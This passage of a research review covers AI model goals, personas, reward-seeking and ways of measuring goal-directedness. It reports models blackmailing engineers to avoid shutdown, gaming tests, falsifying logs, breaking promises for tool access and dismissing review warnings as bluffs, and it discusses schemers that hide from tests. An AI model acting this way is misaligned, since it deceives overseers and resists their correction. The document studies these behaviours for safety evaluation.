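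The probe's predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen on tasks that were not in its training data. The correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87 when the researchers excluded the task's entire topic from that data. A similar probe on a separate model's representation of the text did worse, which suggests that the main probe detected more than the content of the tasks.

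Gilg and colleagues also tested whether the probe's direction affects choices. In Gemma, they added it to the internal activity for one task's words and subtracted it from the activity for the other's. Gemma chose the first task from about 1% to 99% of the time, depending on the sign and strength of the change. A random direction of the same size had no effect. Gemma therefore has a represented objective for choices of this kind, since the quantity both ranks the options and affects the choice. The same intervention did not control Qwen's choices, even though the probe predicted them better, so an accurate probe is not enough to establish a represented objective.

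The researchers then gave Gemma six personas through its prompt, including a mathematician, a slacker and a cruel character called Damien Kross. When they applied the Assistant's probe to Gemma's activity as Kross, its predictions correlated with Kross's utilities at 0.24, which accounts for only about 6% of the variation. If the probe had learned only the Assistant's tastes, this correlation should have been slightly negative, because Kross's utilities correlated with the default Assistant's at −0.15.

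The result was clearer for replies that carried out harmful tasks or harmless versions of them. Under the Assistant, the probe scored the harmless replies 4.5 points higher than the harmful ones, but under Kross it scored the harmful ones 1.2 points higher. In Qwen, the gap shrank under Kross but did not reverse. Adding and subtracting the Assistant's direction also shifted the choices of all six personas in Gemma, and could make Kross choose harmless tasks.

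So the direction seems to measure something like "good by the current character's standards". Characters can share this direction without sharing a goal, just as a chess program can use one evaluation function to play either side by reversing the sign when it switches from White to Black.

Gilg and colleagues examined the probes' errors for signs of a single agent behind the personas. If the Assistant were behind every persona, the errors should lean towards the Assistant's preferences. They leaned much more towards those of the persona used to train the probe. Once the researchers accounted for both the training persona and the target persona, the errors resembled the Assistant's preferences no more than the mathematician's. This is evidence against a hidden Assistant, but choices between everyday tasks would not reveal an agent whose goals affected behaviour only in rare situations.

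The shared scale may also be limited to certain models or kinds of persona. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen into a sadist, putting the character in the weights instead of the prompt, the default Assistant's probe did not work on the sadist (a correlation of −0.10), nor did the sadist's probe work on the Assistant (0.05). In a smaller Llama model, probes did transfer to fine-tuned characters. An evaluator who uses a probe to monitor a model should therefore recheck the probe after any further training.

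### When the Assistant slips

If context selects the persona, the model could switch from the Assistant to another character during a conversation. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied this in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They prompted the models to play 275 roles and recorded the average internal activity for each. The roles varied most along a dimension running from fantastical characters, such as ghosts and bards, to professional ones, such as reviewers and consultants. The default Assistant was close to the professional end. They defined the Assistant Axis as the Assistant's average activity minus the average for the other roles.

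Moving a model along this axis changes who it presents itself as. When told to act as an economist and asked where it comes from, Qwen normally names its developer. After the researchers pushed its activity away from the Assistant end, it replied that it was born in São Paulo. They also took two models that had been pretrained but not post-trained and pushed their activity towards the Assistant end, after which their text described more therapists and consultants. This supports the claim that post-training builds the Assistant partly from characters the model learned in pretraining.

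To study longer conversations, Lu and colleagues had other AI models play the user for up to 15 turns. The three models stayed close to the Assistant when the subject was coding or writing, but moved far from it when a user discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own awareness. The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved from the previous reply. The apparent gradual drift may therefore be mostly a reaction to the user's latest message, although users' messages also depend on how the conversation has gone.

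The further a model's first reply was from the Assistant end, the more often it answered a harmful question on the next turn, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52 in magnitude. The distance does not show which character the model has adopted. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

The researchers also tried to hold models in place with a method they call activation capping:

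h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here *h* is the network's activity at one layer, *v* is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of *h* along the axis, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the position is 3, the formula adds 2*v* to *h*, which raises the position to 5. If the position is 5 or more, nothing changes. The method limits how far the model's activity can move from the Assistant's, without specifying what goals the model should have. Applied to several layers of Qwen and Llama, it reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that use role-play to get around safety training, without lowering performance on four benchmarks.

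### How widely does trained character generalise?

On the persona account, teaching the Assistant better values should improve its behaviour even in situations very different from the training examples. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested this on a known failure. In fictional workplace dilemmas, Claude 4 models acting as agents sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Most of the models' safety training had used chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues think the models therefore treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on how AI systems behave in fiction. In one test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 did misbehave more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

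The table shows how often versions of Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, averaged over three such tests.

| Additional training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also discusses its ethics and values | 3% |
| 85 million tokens of the same kind | about 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users about the users' own dilemmas | about 1% |

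Training on the advice worked as well as 28 times as much training on near-copies of the test, although the AI in the advice examples faced no dilemma and used no tools. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader assessment of misbehaviour. The result depended on the quality of the advice. When Kutasov and colleagues left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have), the rate was 19%. In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, and blackmail fell from 65% to 19%.

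Treating the model as a mixture of characters suggests why reasons might teach it more than actions. A principled assistant and one that is only afraid of getting caught would both refuse to blackmail anyone, so a refusal hardly changes their relative probabilities. But the principled one is much more likely to give a thoughtful explanation. The results don't prove this account, since the advice may have taught the model to reason better about ethics, whichever character it plays.

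The same evidence should also lead to different conclusions if the starting probabilities differ. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found an effect of this kind. They trained models on documents about different specifications of the model's intended behaviour, then gave them identical fine-tuning. The models could end up with different values depending on the specification.

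By contrast, training on examples close to one test may improve behaviour little beyond that test. Kutasov and colleagues report that such examples nearly eliminated the misbehaviour they targeted but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included such examples, almost never blackmailed anyone but still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training examples. An evaluator should therefore test a trained character in situations that differ from its training in form as well as subject, such as by giving the model another name, adding tools or removing the chat format.

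## Does reinforcement learning make reward the model's goal?

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely, so a model trained this way might end up wanting a high score. If so, it would behave well wherever it expected a grader to reward good behaviour, and a good evaluation result would be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. This hypothesis is an alternative to the persona account, in which a model's aims come mainly from characters it learned in pretraining.

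### What a policy-gradient update changes

Developers mostly train language models with policy-gradient methods. In the simplest version, when a response *y* to a prompt *x* earns a reward R, the training program changes the weights θ by

Δθ = η (R − b) ∇ ln π(y | x)

Here η is a small step size, *b* is a baseline such as the average reward for similar attempts, and ∇ ln π(y | x) is the direction in weight space that makes the response more likely. The reward only sets the size and sign of the weight change, so the network, like the thermostat described earlier, need not contain a representation of reward.

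The update strengthens whatever computation made the response likely, and there may be more than one. Suppose a coding model chooses between two patches. It adds *w*₁ to a patch's score if the patch passes the tests and *w*₂ if it meets the specification, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In ordinary tasks, one patch does both and the other does neither, so rewarding the first raises *w*₁ and *w*₂ by the same amount. If they start at 0.2 and 1.0, training might take them to 2.2 and 3.0.

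Suppose a test is faulty, so that one patch passes the tests and the other meets the specification. The model picks the one that meets the specification 69% of the time, just as it would have before training. Training on faulty tests would change this, because each time the grader rewarded a patch for passing them, *w*₁ would rise and *w*₂ would fall. A third weight, for whether the model expects the grader to reward the patch, would grow whether or not the tests were faulty. Real networks are more complicated than this sum, but the example shows why training could plausibly produce reward-seeking and why the update alone does not guarantee it.

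Researchers noticed the gap between reward and goal before language models became agents. Evan Hubinger and colleagues warned in 2019 that training could produce a learned optimiser, a model that searches for ways to achieve an objective, and that this objective might differ from the one used in training. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated goal misgeneralisation, in which a model stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known case, in which a game-playing agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. The agent need not have been an optimiser, since a habit of running right would have produced the same behaviour.

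### Is reward the optimisation target?

The AI researcher Alex Turner made the general case in 2022 that reward is not what trained agents pursue. His argument contains three claims:

1. Nothing in the definition of reinforcement learning makes reward the trained policy's goal.
2. In practice, reward functions do not express how good outcomes are. They determine which computations training strengthens.
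3. Systems trained by reinforcement learning will not mainly pursue the reward signal for its own sake.

The first claim follows from the update rule. Reward shaping supports the second, as in the earlier example of the agent rewarded for reading a specification.

The third claim is a prediction, which Turner illustrated with an imagined robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's decisions are about rubbish, so training strengthens computations about rubbish. If the robot later works out what the button does, it will have no established habit of acting for the sake of reward. It may also have a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of tidying up. Turner also compared training to evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants without making this their main aim.

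By 2025, language models were often cheating on coding tests, and some readers thought this refuted Turner's argument that reinforcement learning need not make reward the model's goal. Turner replied in December 2025 that they were confusing two behaviours. In specification gaming, a model finds an unintended way to pass a check, for example by writing the expected answers into the code. In reward optimisation, a model tries to increase the reward itself, for example by rewriting the reward function. Nearly all the observed cheating was specification gaming. When Anthropic gradually trained a model towards editing its own reward function, the model did so in far fewer than 1% of about 33,000 trials.

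*Confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes behaviour that training reinforces because the reward is faulty from cheating on a task set in the prompt. A model that flatters users because its reward model favoured flattery is an example of the first, but it isn't cheating on a task. The two problems need different remedies, and both can occur in a model that doesn't have reward as its goal.

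Turner has withdrawn his 2022 argument that an agent would know nothing about reward early in training, so training could not strengthen thoughts about it. But language models know what reward is before reinforcement learning begins, and they have read many stories about AI systems that pursue it. He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did, but still predicts that standard training won't produce a model that reliably tampers with its reward at the expense of the task.

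Critics disagree about what the argument achieves. Some consider the first claim familiar to experts, and would just distinguish what the training algorithm optimises from what the policy optimises. Others say that the argument covers a narrow class of algorithms, and that people and language models do pursue reward. One commenter suggested a middle position, that models such as OpenAI's o3 try to "solve the task" but interpret this as something closer to what earns reward than to what the user meant. Another pointed to a model that had to make a program run faster and overwrote the timer. This case is hard to classify because the timer both measures success at the task and determines the score.

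*Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* accepts the narrower claim that a policy trained with current methods does not necessarily act to maximise the reward function. It adds that researchers are trying to build systems that do maximise reward. The third claim might therefore hold for today's methods but not for later ones.

There is also a large middle ground between the two sides of this dispute. A model might never tamper with its reward function but still choose its answers according to what it believes the grader rewards. Much of this behaviour falls outside Turner's definition of reward optimisation, but it raises most of the same problems for an evaluator.

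### Which motives score equally well in training?

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, approach the question by asking which motives would cause themselves to survive training. By a motive for X, they mean a pattern in the model that favours actions it predicts will lead to X. This describes behaviour and does not imply any particular mechanism. Their example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model. In simplified form, their causal graph is

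actions → tests passed and reward-model score → reward → influence in deployment → long-term outcomes

Reinforcement learning strengthens the motives behind high-reward actions, which gives those motives more influence over the model's actions in deployment. To predict whether a motive will survive, we place its target on the graph and ask whether pursuing that target would produce high reward.

| Motive | Why it can earn full reward in training | Likely behaviour in deployment |
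|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | It aims at reward directly | Does what it expects a grader to reward; unclear if there is no grader |
| Influence-seeking | It needs reward to gain influence | Keeps up the behaviour that got it deployed |
| Scheming for a long-term outcome, such as more paperclips | It needs influence, and therefore reward | Seeks power that would help to bring about the outcome |
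| A bundle of narrower motives, such as passing tests and pleasing the reward model | In the right proportions, they add up to the reward | Depends on the bundle; may closely resemble training |

The motive developers want is missing from the table because it usually earns less reward. For example, an assistant that reports a faulty test doesn't get the reward it would have received for cheating. Better graders would narrow the difference. Developers can also change the instructions to ask for what the grader rewards, so that following them no longer reduces the reward.

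Training can strengthen a general motive more than any single motive in a bundle of narrow ones, because the general motive contributes to success in more kinds of task. If success in each of ten kinds of task adds 0.2 to the strength of every motive that contributed to it, a motive active in all ten gains 2, while a motive specific to one kind gains 0.2. A general motive can also guide behaviour in a new kind of task, for which the model has no specific habit yet. But if developers use only a few kinds of grader, one narrow motive for each may be enough.

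Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that their framework can describe any behaviour, as can a utility function over whole histories. The framework makes predictions only when a few motives have to explain behaviour in many situations.

### What decides between motives that tie?

Mallen and Shlegeris compare reinforcement learning to Bayesian inference, as Korbak and colleagues did for training with a KL penalty. On this view, the motive a model ends up with depends on its starting point as well as the reward. Suppose training multiplies the odds of one motive over another by *e* raised to the power of *k* times the first motive's average reward minus the second's, where *k* grows with the amount of training. An honest motive yields an average reward of 0.95 per task and starts out 90 times as likely as reward-seeking, which yields 1. The honest motive is still 33 times as likely at *k* = 20,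 but reward-seeking is about 245 times as likely at *k* = 200. A scheming motive that also yields 1 keeps its original odds against reward-seeking however long training continues.

The starting odds, or priors, therefore matter most where the rewards are equal. Pretraining favours behaviour like that in human text and limits which cheats a model tries, and therefore which ones training can reinforce. Simplicity may favour one general aim over many special ones. The counting argument favours scheming, since a huge number of long-term goals would all lead a model to earn reward in training. Pressure for speed works against scheming, because a schemer has to reason from its distant goal back to the current task. A reward-seeker can skip that step, and a model acting from fixed habit can skip more. Nobody has measured how strong these effects are, so the theoretical model is more useful for identifying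 candidates than for ranking them.

Testing by developers also selects among models. In an "honest test", a developer credibly offers a model high reward for harmful or useless behaviour. A reward-seeker should accept, while an influence-seeker should refuse so that it gets deployed. If developers discard every model that fails such tests, they remove the reward-seekers but keep any schemers that hide well. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes related motives, such as seeking reinforcement of each individual action, and warns that honest tests may miss some of them.

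The order of events may also matter, because a model caught using a crude cheat early in training may never try a subtler one that would have worked. Mallen and Shlegeris concede that their approach helps little if such accidents matter most, or if future AI systems reflect on their goals and revise them.

### Models that reason about their graders

Some models write about graders unprompted. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied part of o3's reinforcement learning that took place before OpenAI gave the model any safety training. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about grading or oversight that isn't part of the task's scenario. For example, a model given an impossible coding task might speculate about hidden tests.

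Metagaming increased over this part of training in tests of both alignment and ability. On alignment tests that the model had not trained on, the share of responses in which it explicitly said the task looked like an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Metagaming also rose in a log-falsification test where the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning does not explain the trend. The model also searched its environment more often for a grading program.

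Incentives also affected metagaming. In one test, reasoning about evaluation became much more common over training when the prompt included a warning that a high score would block the model's deployment, but not when a low score would block it. Metagaming could also increase without behaviour getting worse. In a survey about power-seeking, the model reasoned about reward in increasingly varied ways, but its rate of misaligned actions ended up near where it started.

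*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* tests what a model does when an instruction conflicts with its grader. The prompt asks for one kind of number, but a stray hint indicates that the grader rewards another. A late o3 checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training) followed the hint more often than an early one. It still did so when the researchers wrote the hint in Brainfuck, a programming language designed to be almost unreadable. Over training, the model also became more likely to follow hints labelled "score" or "grade", but it did not follow those labelled "cost" or "loss", so it was responding to the label's meaning.

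Warnings reduced this behaviour but did not eliminate it. When the prompt included a warning that a person would review the reasoning behind any violation, the late checkpoint sometimes concluded that the warning was a bluff. The deployed version of o3 followed the hint less often.

Safety training had uneven effects on metagaming. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared the late checkpoint with the deployed model. On the impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% of responses. In a test that gave the model a reason to underperform, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In the log-falsification test, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The last result is encouraging if the model learned to value honesty for its own sake, but it may instead have learned not to write down its thoughts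 about graders.

Such reasoning was rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal coding conversations at OpenAI and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT turns. The two samples came from different models, and the figures include only reasoning that the models wrote down.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model's written reasoning can omit what influenced its answer, or mention a grader that had no effect on it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark et al., 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore tests whether a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

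The researchers fine-tuned models on synthetic articles, memos and textbooks that describe a fictional world. The documents cover what various authorities reward but never show an AI acting on that information, so a model can't simply copy the behaviour. The researchers didn't put the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model may disbelieve it or recognise a test. In one trial, GPT-5.5 identified such a conflict between the grader and the user as a test and sided with the user.

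The first attempts changed one authority's preference at a time and failed. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style, inferred that the leadership would want to comply, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that learns what a grader likes may infer that users like it too.

The final method puts two authorities in conflict:

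1. Choose two incompatible ways of writing code, such as building a list with a compact "comprehension" or with an explicit loop.
2. Train one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and another authority prefers loops.
3. Train a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
4. Give both copies the same tasks, with no mention of these preferences, and compare how often they use comprehensions.

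If G is the grader, D the other authority and *f* the feature, the grader gap is

gap = rate of *f* (G prefers *f*, D prefers not-*f*) − rate of *f* (G prefers not-*f*, D prefers *f*)

A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points. One that ignores both authorities has a gap of zero, and one that follows the other authority has a negative gap. When they average over several features, Højmark and colleagues replace each rate *p* with its log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), because a rate already near 0% or 100% can't get much closer to that limit. A rise from 90% to 99% multiplies the odds by 11, while a rise from 50% to 59% multiplies them by 1.44.

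The other authorities were users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. The researchers also varied quotation marks and error handling. Like the choice between comprehensions and loops, these choices have no correct answer. Testing three features with six pairs of authorities in both directions required 36 fine-tuned models for each checkpoint.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from the o3 run without safety training, using 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the grader gap rose from the early to the late checkpoints against each of the three rivals, while gaps between pairs that did not include the grader changed comparatively little. The rise was clearest on short Python problems and on tasks involving a promise, and the evidence was mixed on two other sets. One possible explanation is that later checkpoints might absorb the documents better, which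 would magnify an existing lean towards the grader. The researchers found that neither this nor the several other explanations they examined adequately accounted for the rise.

### Honesty that depends on the grader

Quotation marks are harmless, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment with honesty. One set of documents describes a grader that rewards finishing tasks by any means and leaders who demand honesty. The other set swaps these preferences. In the test, the model needs a file-editing tool to complete a coding task, but a supervisor grants access only if the model promises never to use that tool.

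| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds. A second test, in which the model could avoid penalties by falsifying a regulatory report, showed a similar pattern.

The late checkpoint was already breaking its promises at a rate close to 87% before it read any documents, and documents about a grader that values completion changed little. Documents about a grader that values honesty had a much larger effect, lowering the rate to 9%. An evaluator who saw only the 9% would have called this model fairly trustworthy.

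In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalls that the leadership treats broken promises as serious failures, predicts that the grader will run unit tests, and decides to break its promise. The model could state what its developers wanted, so ignorance doesn't explain its choice. But the researchers picked this transcript as a clear example, and other choices may have had more complicated causes.

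### Does the measure find known reward-seekers?

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please the user, the grader or the leadership. On short Python problems, each version sided with the authority it had learned to please. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader over the user when the two conflicted. The researchers attribute this to weak training and the original model's lean towards graders. The size of a single gap is therefore less informative than how much the gap changes between two versions of the same model.

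A more independent check used models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained by reinforcement learning on coding tasks, where they learned to cheat by editing the test files. The average grader gap on the choice between comprehensions and loops was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, it rose from 2 to 15. Redwood's staff also had the impression that gpt-oss-120b became more strongly reward-seeking than Kimi.

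The documents never mentioned editing test files, and a habit of editing them would not make a model switch from loops to comprehensions when its beliefs about the grader change. These models had therefore learned more than that habit. This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning on a faulty reward can produce a general sensitivity to graders.

This evidence is limited to particular models and tasks. The o3 result comes from one training run, the tasks were mostly short, and the checkpoints had not received the safety training that OpenAI gives deployed models. Fine-tuning on the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. A gap of zero would be hard to interpret, because the researchers had to adjust their documents extensively before the method worked, and the models did not always recall the planted facts during tasks.

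### Approval as an end or as a means

The grader gap does not show why a model follows its grader. One model might value approval for its own sake, and another might seek approval to avoid retraining while it waits for a chance to pursue something else. Both would break the promise when the grader rewards completion. They should behave differently once the grader can no longer affect them, because the second model would no longer have a reason to please it.

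In a discussion of the toy environment, one commenter argued that o3's late checkpoint probably wanted reward for its own sake, because a schemer would not give itself away by cheating so obviously. The reply was that the checkpoint had not yet had any safety training, so it may have seen little danger in being caught, and that developers were unlikely to rebuild a model over a wrongly chosen number. The checkpoint's reasoning was also too convoluted to settle the matter, since it often argued that nobody would notice the cheat or that the developers intended it. An honest test that makes the model an offer works only if the model believes the offer and thinks accepting it has a downside.

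Activity inside the network can at least show that a model is representing a grader when its written reasoning doesn't mention one. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that an internal monitor detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing an internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. The representation therefore affects behaviour, but it could serve either motive.

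### Habits, and tasks that look graded

Reward can also leave behind habits that no longer depend on any belief about a grader. In *models may behave differently in graded episodes*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2026) distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit". Claude Fable 5's stylistic tics are an example of such reflexes. The model can explain why a phrase annoys a particular user and then use it again. A model flexibly pursuing approval would drop the phrase once it had evidence that the phrase failed. An evaluator can therefore tell the two apart by changing what a behaviour achieves and checking whether the behaviour changes too.

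nostalgebraist also suggests that flexible reward-pursuit appears mainly in tasks that look as if someone will grade them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Yet nostalgebraist uses the model almost daily and can't recall seeing it cheat. One of the researchers behind the metagaming study objected that other users regularly see models cheat in everyday coding. nostalgebraist replied that this fits the suggestion, because some everyday tasks resemble graded ones. Højmark and colleagues similarly treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a given kind of task, and not as a trait that a model either has or lacks.

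Another commenter thought a task's length might matter more than whether it looks graded. In a long run without supervision, a model has more chances to get stuck and nobody to correct it, and graded training tasks tend to be long and unsupervised. To separate the two explanations, an evaluator could compare a long, unsupervised task with no sign of a grader to a short, closely supervised one with an obvious grader.

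## How can goal-directedness be measured?

The grader gap tests for one goal. A more general measure would show how strongly a model pursues any given goal, or whether it pursues one at all. Researchers have proposed several such measures, which differ partly because philosophers disagree about what it takes to have a goal.

### What counts as having a goal?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. We could calculate what its circuits will do, work through its program, or assume that it wants to win and ask which move would serve that aim best. He called the last approach the intentional stance. He thought that if we can reliably predict something's behaviour this way, it really has the beliefs and desires we attribute to it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) applies a graded version of this view to language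 models, in which a system has a belief to the extent that attributing it helps us predict what the system does. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the stance as a method of prediction that leaves open whether a model really has intentions.

The intentional stance may be too permissive, since we can also predict a thermostat by saying that it wants the room to be warm. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests a stricter condition, that a goal should unite behaviours that no single mechanism explains. An animal seeking food meets this condition because it does so in many different ways, in response to different sights and smells, and no single physiological explanation covers just those behaviours. A thermostat fails because one simple mechanism explains everything it does. A coding assistant might meet the condition if it rewrites a function, installs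 a library and asks the user for a missing file, and these actions have little in common except that each helps to get a program running.

Representationalists hold that an agent has a desire only if it has an internal state that represents what it wants and plays the right causal role in its behaviour, so predictable behaviour alone is not enough. This requirement is close to the definition of a represented objective.

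In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) apply both views to chatbots and find strong evidence that language models represent the world. For example, researchers trained a network only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, and could read the contents of each square from the network's internal activity with an error rate of 1.7%. Whether chatbots have desires is less clear. Coding agents divide a task into steps, run tests and change their plans when something fails, which looks like pursuing a goal. But users set the goals, each session usually starts afresh, and a small change to the prompt can greatly change their behaviour.

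Goldstein and Levinstein consider this instability potentially the most serious objection, and sketch two replies. Each conversation might produce a separate agent with its own goals, or one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the different outputs. If each conversation has its own agent, a goal observed in one is weak evidence about goals in the next, whereas a stable goal of pleasing the user predicts that behaviour will vary with what the user seems to want. Goldstein and Levinstein don't decide between the replies, but expect representationalists to find it easier to do so, because researchers can inspect everything inside a network.

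*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) gives a test for intent that requires no view about internal states. Roughly, a system intended an outcome if it behaves differently once that outcome is already certain. Suppose a user reports a heart attack and GPT-4 tells them to call an ambulance. If the model moves on to other advice when the user says an ambulance is on its way, its first answer was aimed at getting an ambulance called. A model that merely associated heart attacks with that instruction would repeat it.

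### Scoring a goal by how well it predicts choices

MacDermott and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a number, which they call maximum-entropy goal-directedness. To calculate it for a single decision:

1. Choose a utility function U, such as 1 if a mouse gets some cheese and −1 if it doesn't.
2. For each level of success, find the most random policy that achieves it. This policy chooses option *a* with a probability proportional to exp(βU(a)). At β = 0 it guesses, and as β grows it picks the best option more and more reliably.
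3. Find the β that best predicts the agent's actual choices, judged by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to each choice.
4. Subtract the score that uniform guessing would get.

For a decision with *n* options, the result is

MEG = max over β of E[ln π_β(a)] − ln(1/n)

Using the most random policy at each level avoids further assumptions about how the agent behaves, and trying every β allows an imperfect agent to count as pursuing the goal.

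Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse can smell where it is. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, a large β gives its choices a probability close to 1, so the average logarithm of that probability is close to 0. Guessing at random gives an average of ln 0.5 = −0.69. The score is the difference between the two averages, which is 0.69, or ln 2. If the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best β is 0.69, which gives the right choice a probability of 80%. The average logarithm is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, and the score is 0.19.

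We can also read the score as the amount of evidence that each choice provides for the goal.

| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | Score | Odds for the goal over guessing after 20 typical choices |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 to 1 |
| 60% | 0.02 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 80% | 0.19 | 47 to 1 |
| 100% | 0.69 | about 1,000,000 to 1 |

The highest possible score rises with the number of decisions and options, so an evaluator can't directly compare scores from a short task and a long one.

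### Which outcomes the goal may concern

This measure would give every deterministic policy the maximum score for the trivial utility function that rewards its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues avoid the problem by letting the evaluator define utility over other variables, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. A mouse that always turns left scores 0.69 for the goal of turning left but 0 for the goal of getting cheese, because it finds the cheese only half the time. An agent also scores 0 for any outcome it can't affect.

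For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that scoring a language model against its own text would not be very insightful. An evaluator could instead score how directed a coding assistant is at a particular outcome, such as the user's program running a week later. But a low score means only that the assistant isn't directed at the outcomes the evaluator thought to measure.

If the evaluator has no particular goal in mind, a program can search a family of utility functions for the one with the highest goal-directedness score. MacDermott and colleagues tried this on a small grid where an agent has to reach a goal region without stepping off a cliff. They enlarged the region in stages and computed an optimal policy for each version. The score for the true reward fell as the region grew, because more policies do well when the goal is easy, so success is weaker evidence that the agent is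 pursuing it. The score from the search stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest squares of the region, so someone relying on the search would have concluded that it wanted only those squares, although its policy was optimal for reaching any square in the region.

The measure also has trouble distinguishing means from ends. Suppose a coding assistant can affect a product's release date only through whether the tests pass. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the assistant then scores at least as high for some goal about the tests as for any goal about the release date. This helps an evaluator who can't wait for the release, because if the assistant is pursuing a release date, it will also score as pursuing some goal about the tests. But the evaluator can't tell from the score whether the assistant wants the tests to pass for their own sake.

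To compute the measure, researchers must be able to run other policies in the same environment, and the calculation may be infeasible in large environments. MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure only on small grids.

### Separating effort from ability

A model that does badly at a task may lack the ability or may not be using it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its abilities for the goal it has received:

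GD = (achieved − random) / (attainable − random)

Here "achieved" is the model's average result, "random" is the average result of choosing actions at random, and "attainable" is the average result the model would achieve if it fully used its abilities. If random actions earn 2 points and a model achieves 7 but could attain 10, its score is 5/8, or 0.625. A less able model that also achieves 7, but could attain no more than that, scores 1.

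Finding the attainable result is the hard part. Everitt and colleagues used tasks they could split into parts, tested models on each part, and used the results to calculate how well the models should do on the whole task. The tasks take place in Blocksworld, a simulated table with three to five blocks, each 5 to 10 cm high. Measurements of a block's height are noisy, with a standard deviation of 10% of the height, but the model can measure a block any number of times.

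| Task | Goal | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Build the tallest possible tower from two blocks of unknown height | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive effort | Given the heights, divide all the blocks into two towers of similar height | Listing, evaluating and selecting arrangements |
| Plan and execute | Build those towers too, despite random errors and distracting text | The same, plus building a given arrangement |
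| Combined | The same, but with unknown heights | All of the above |

For the first task, the researchers measured each model's error when it only had to estimate one block's height. They then simulated the task by adding errors of that size to the true heights, choosing the two blocks that looked tallest, and recording the height of the resulting tower. The attainable result was the average tower height over 10,000 simulations.

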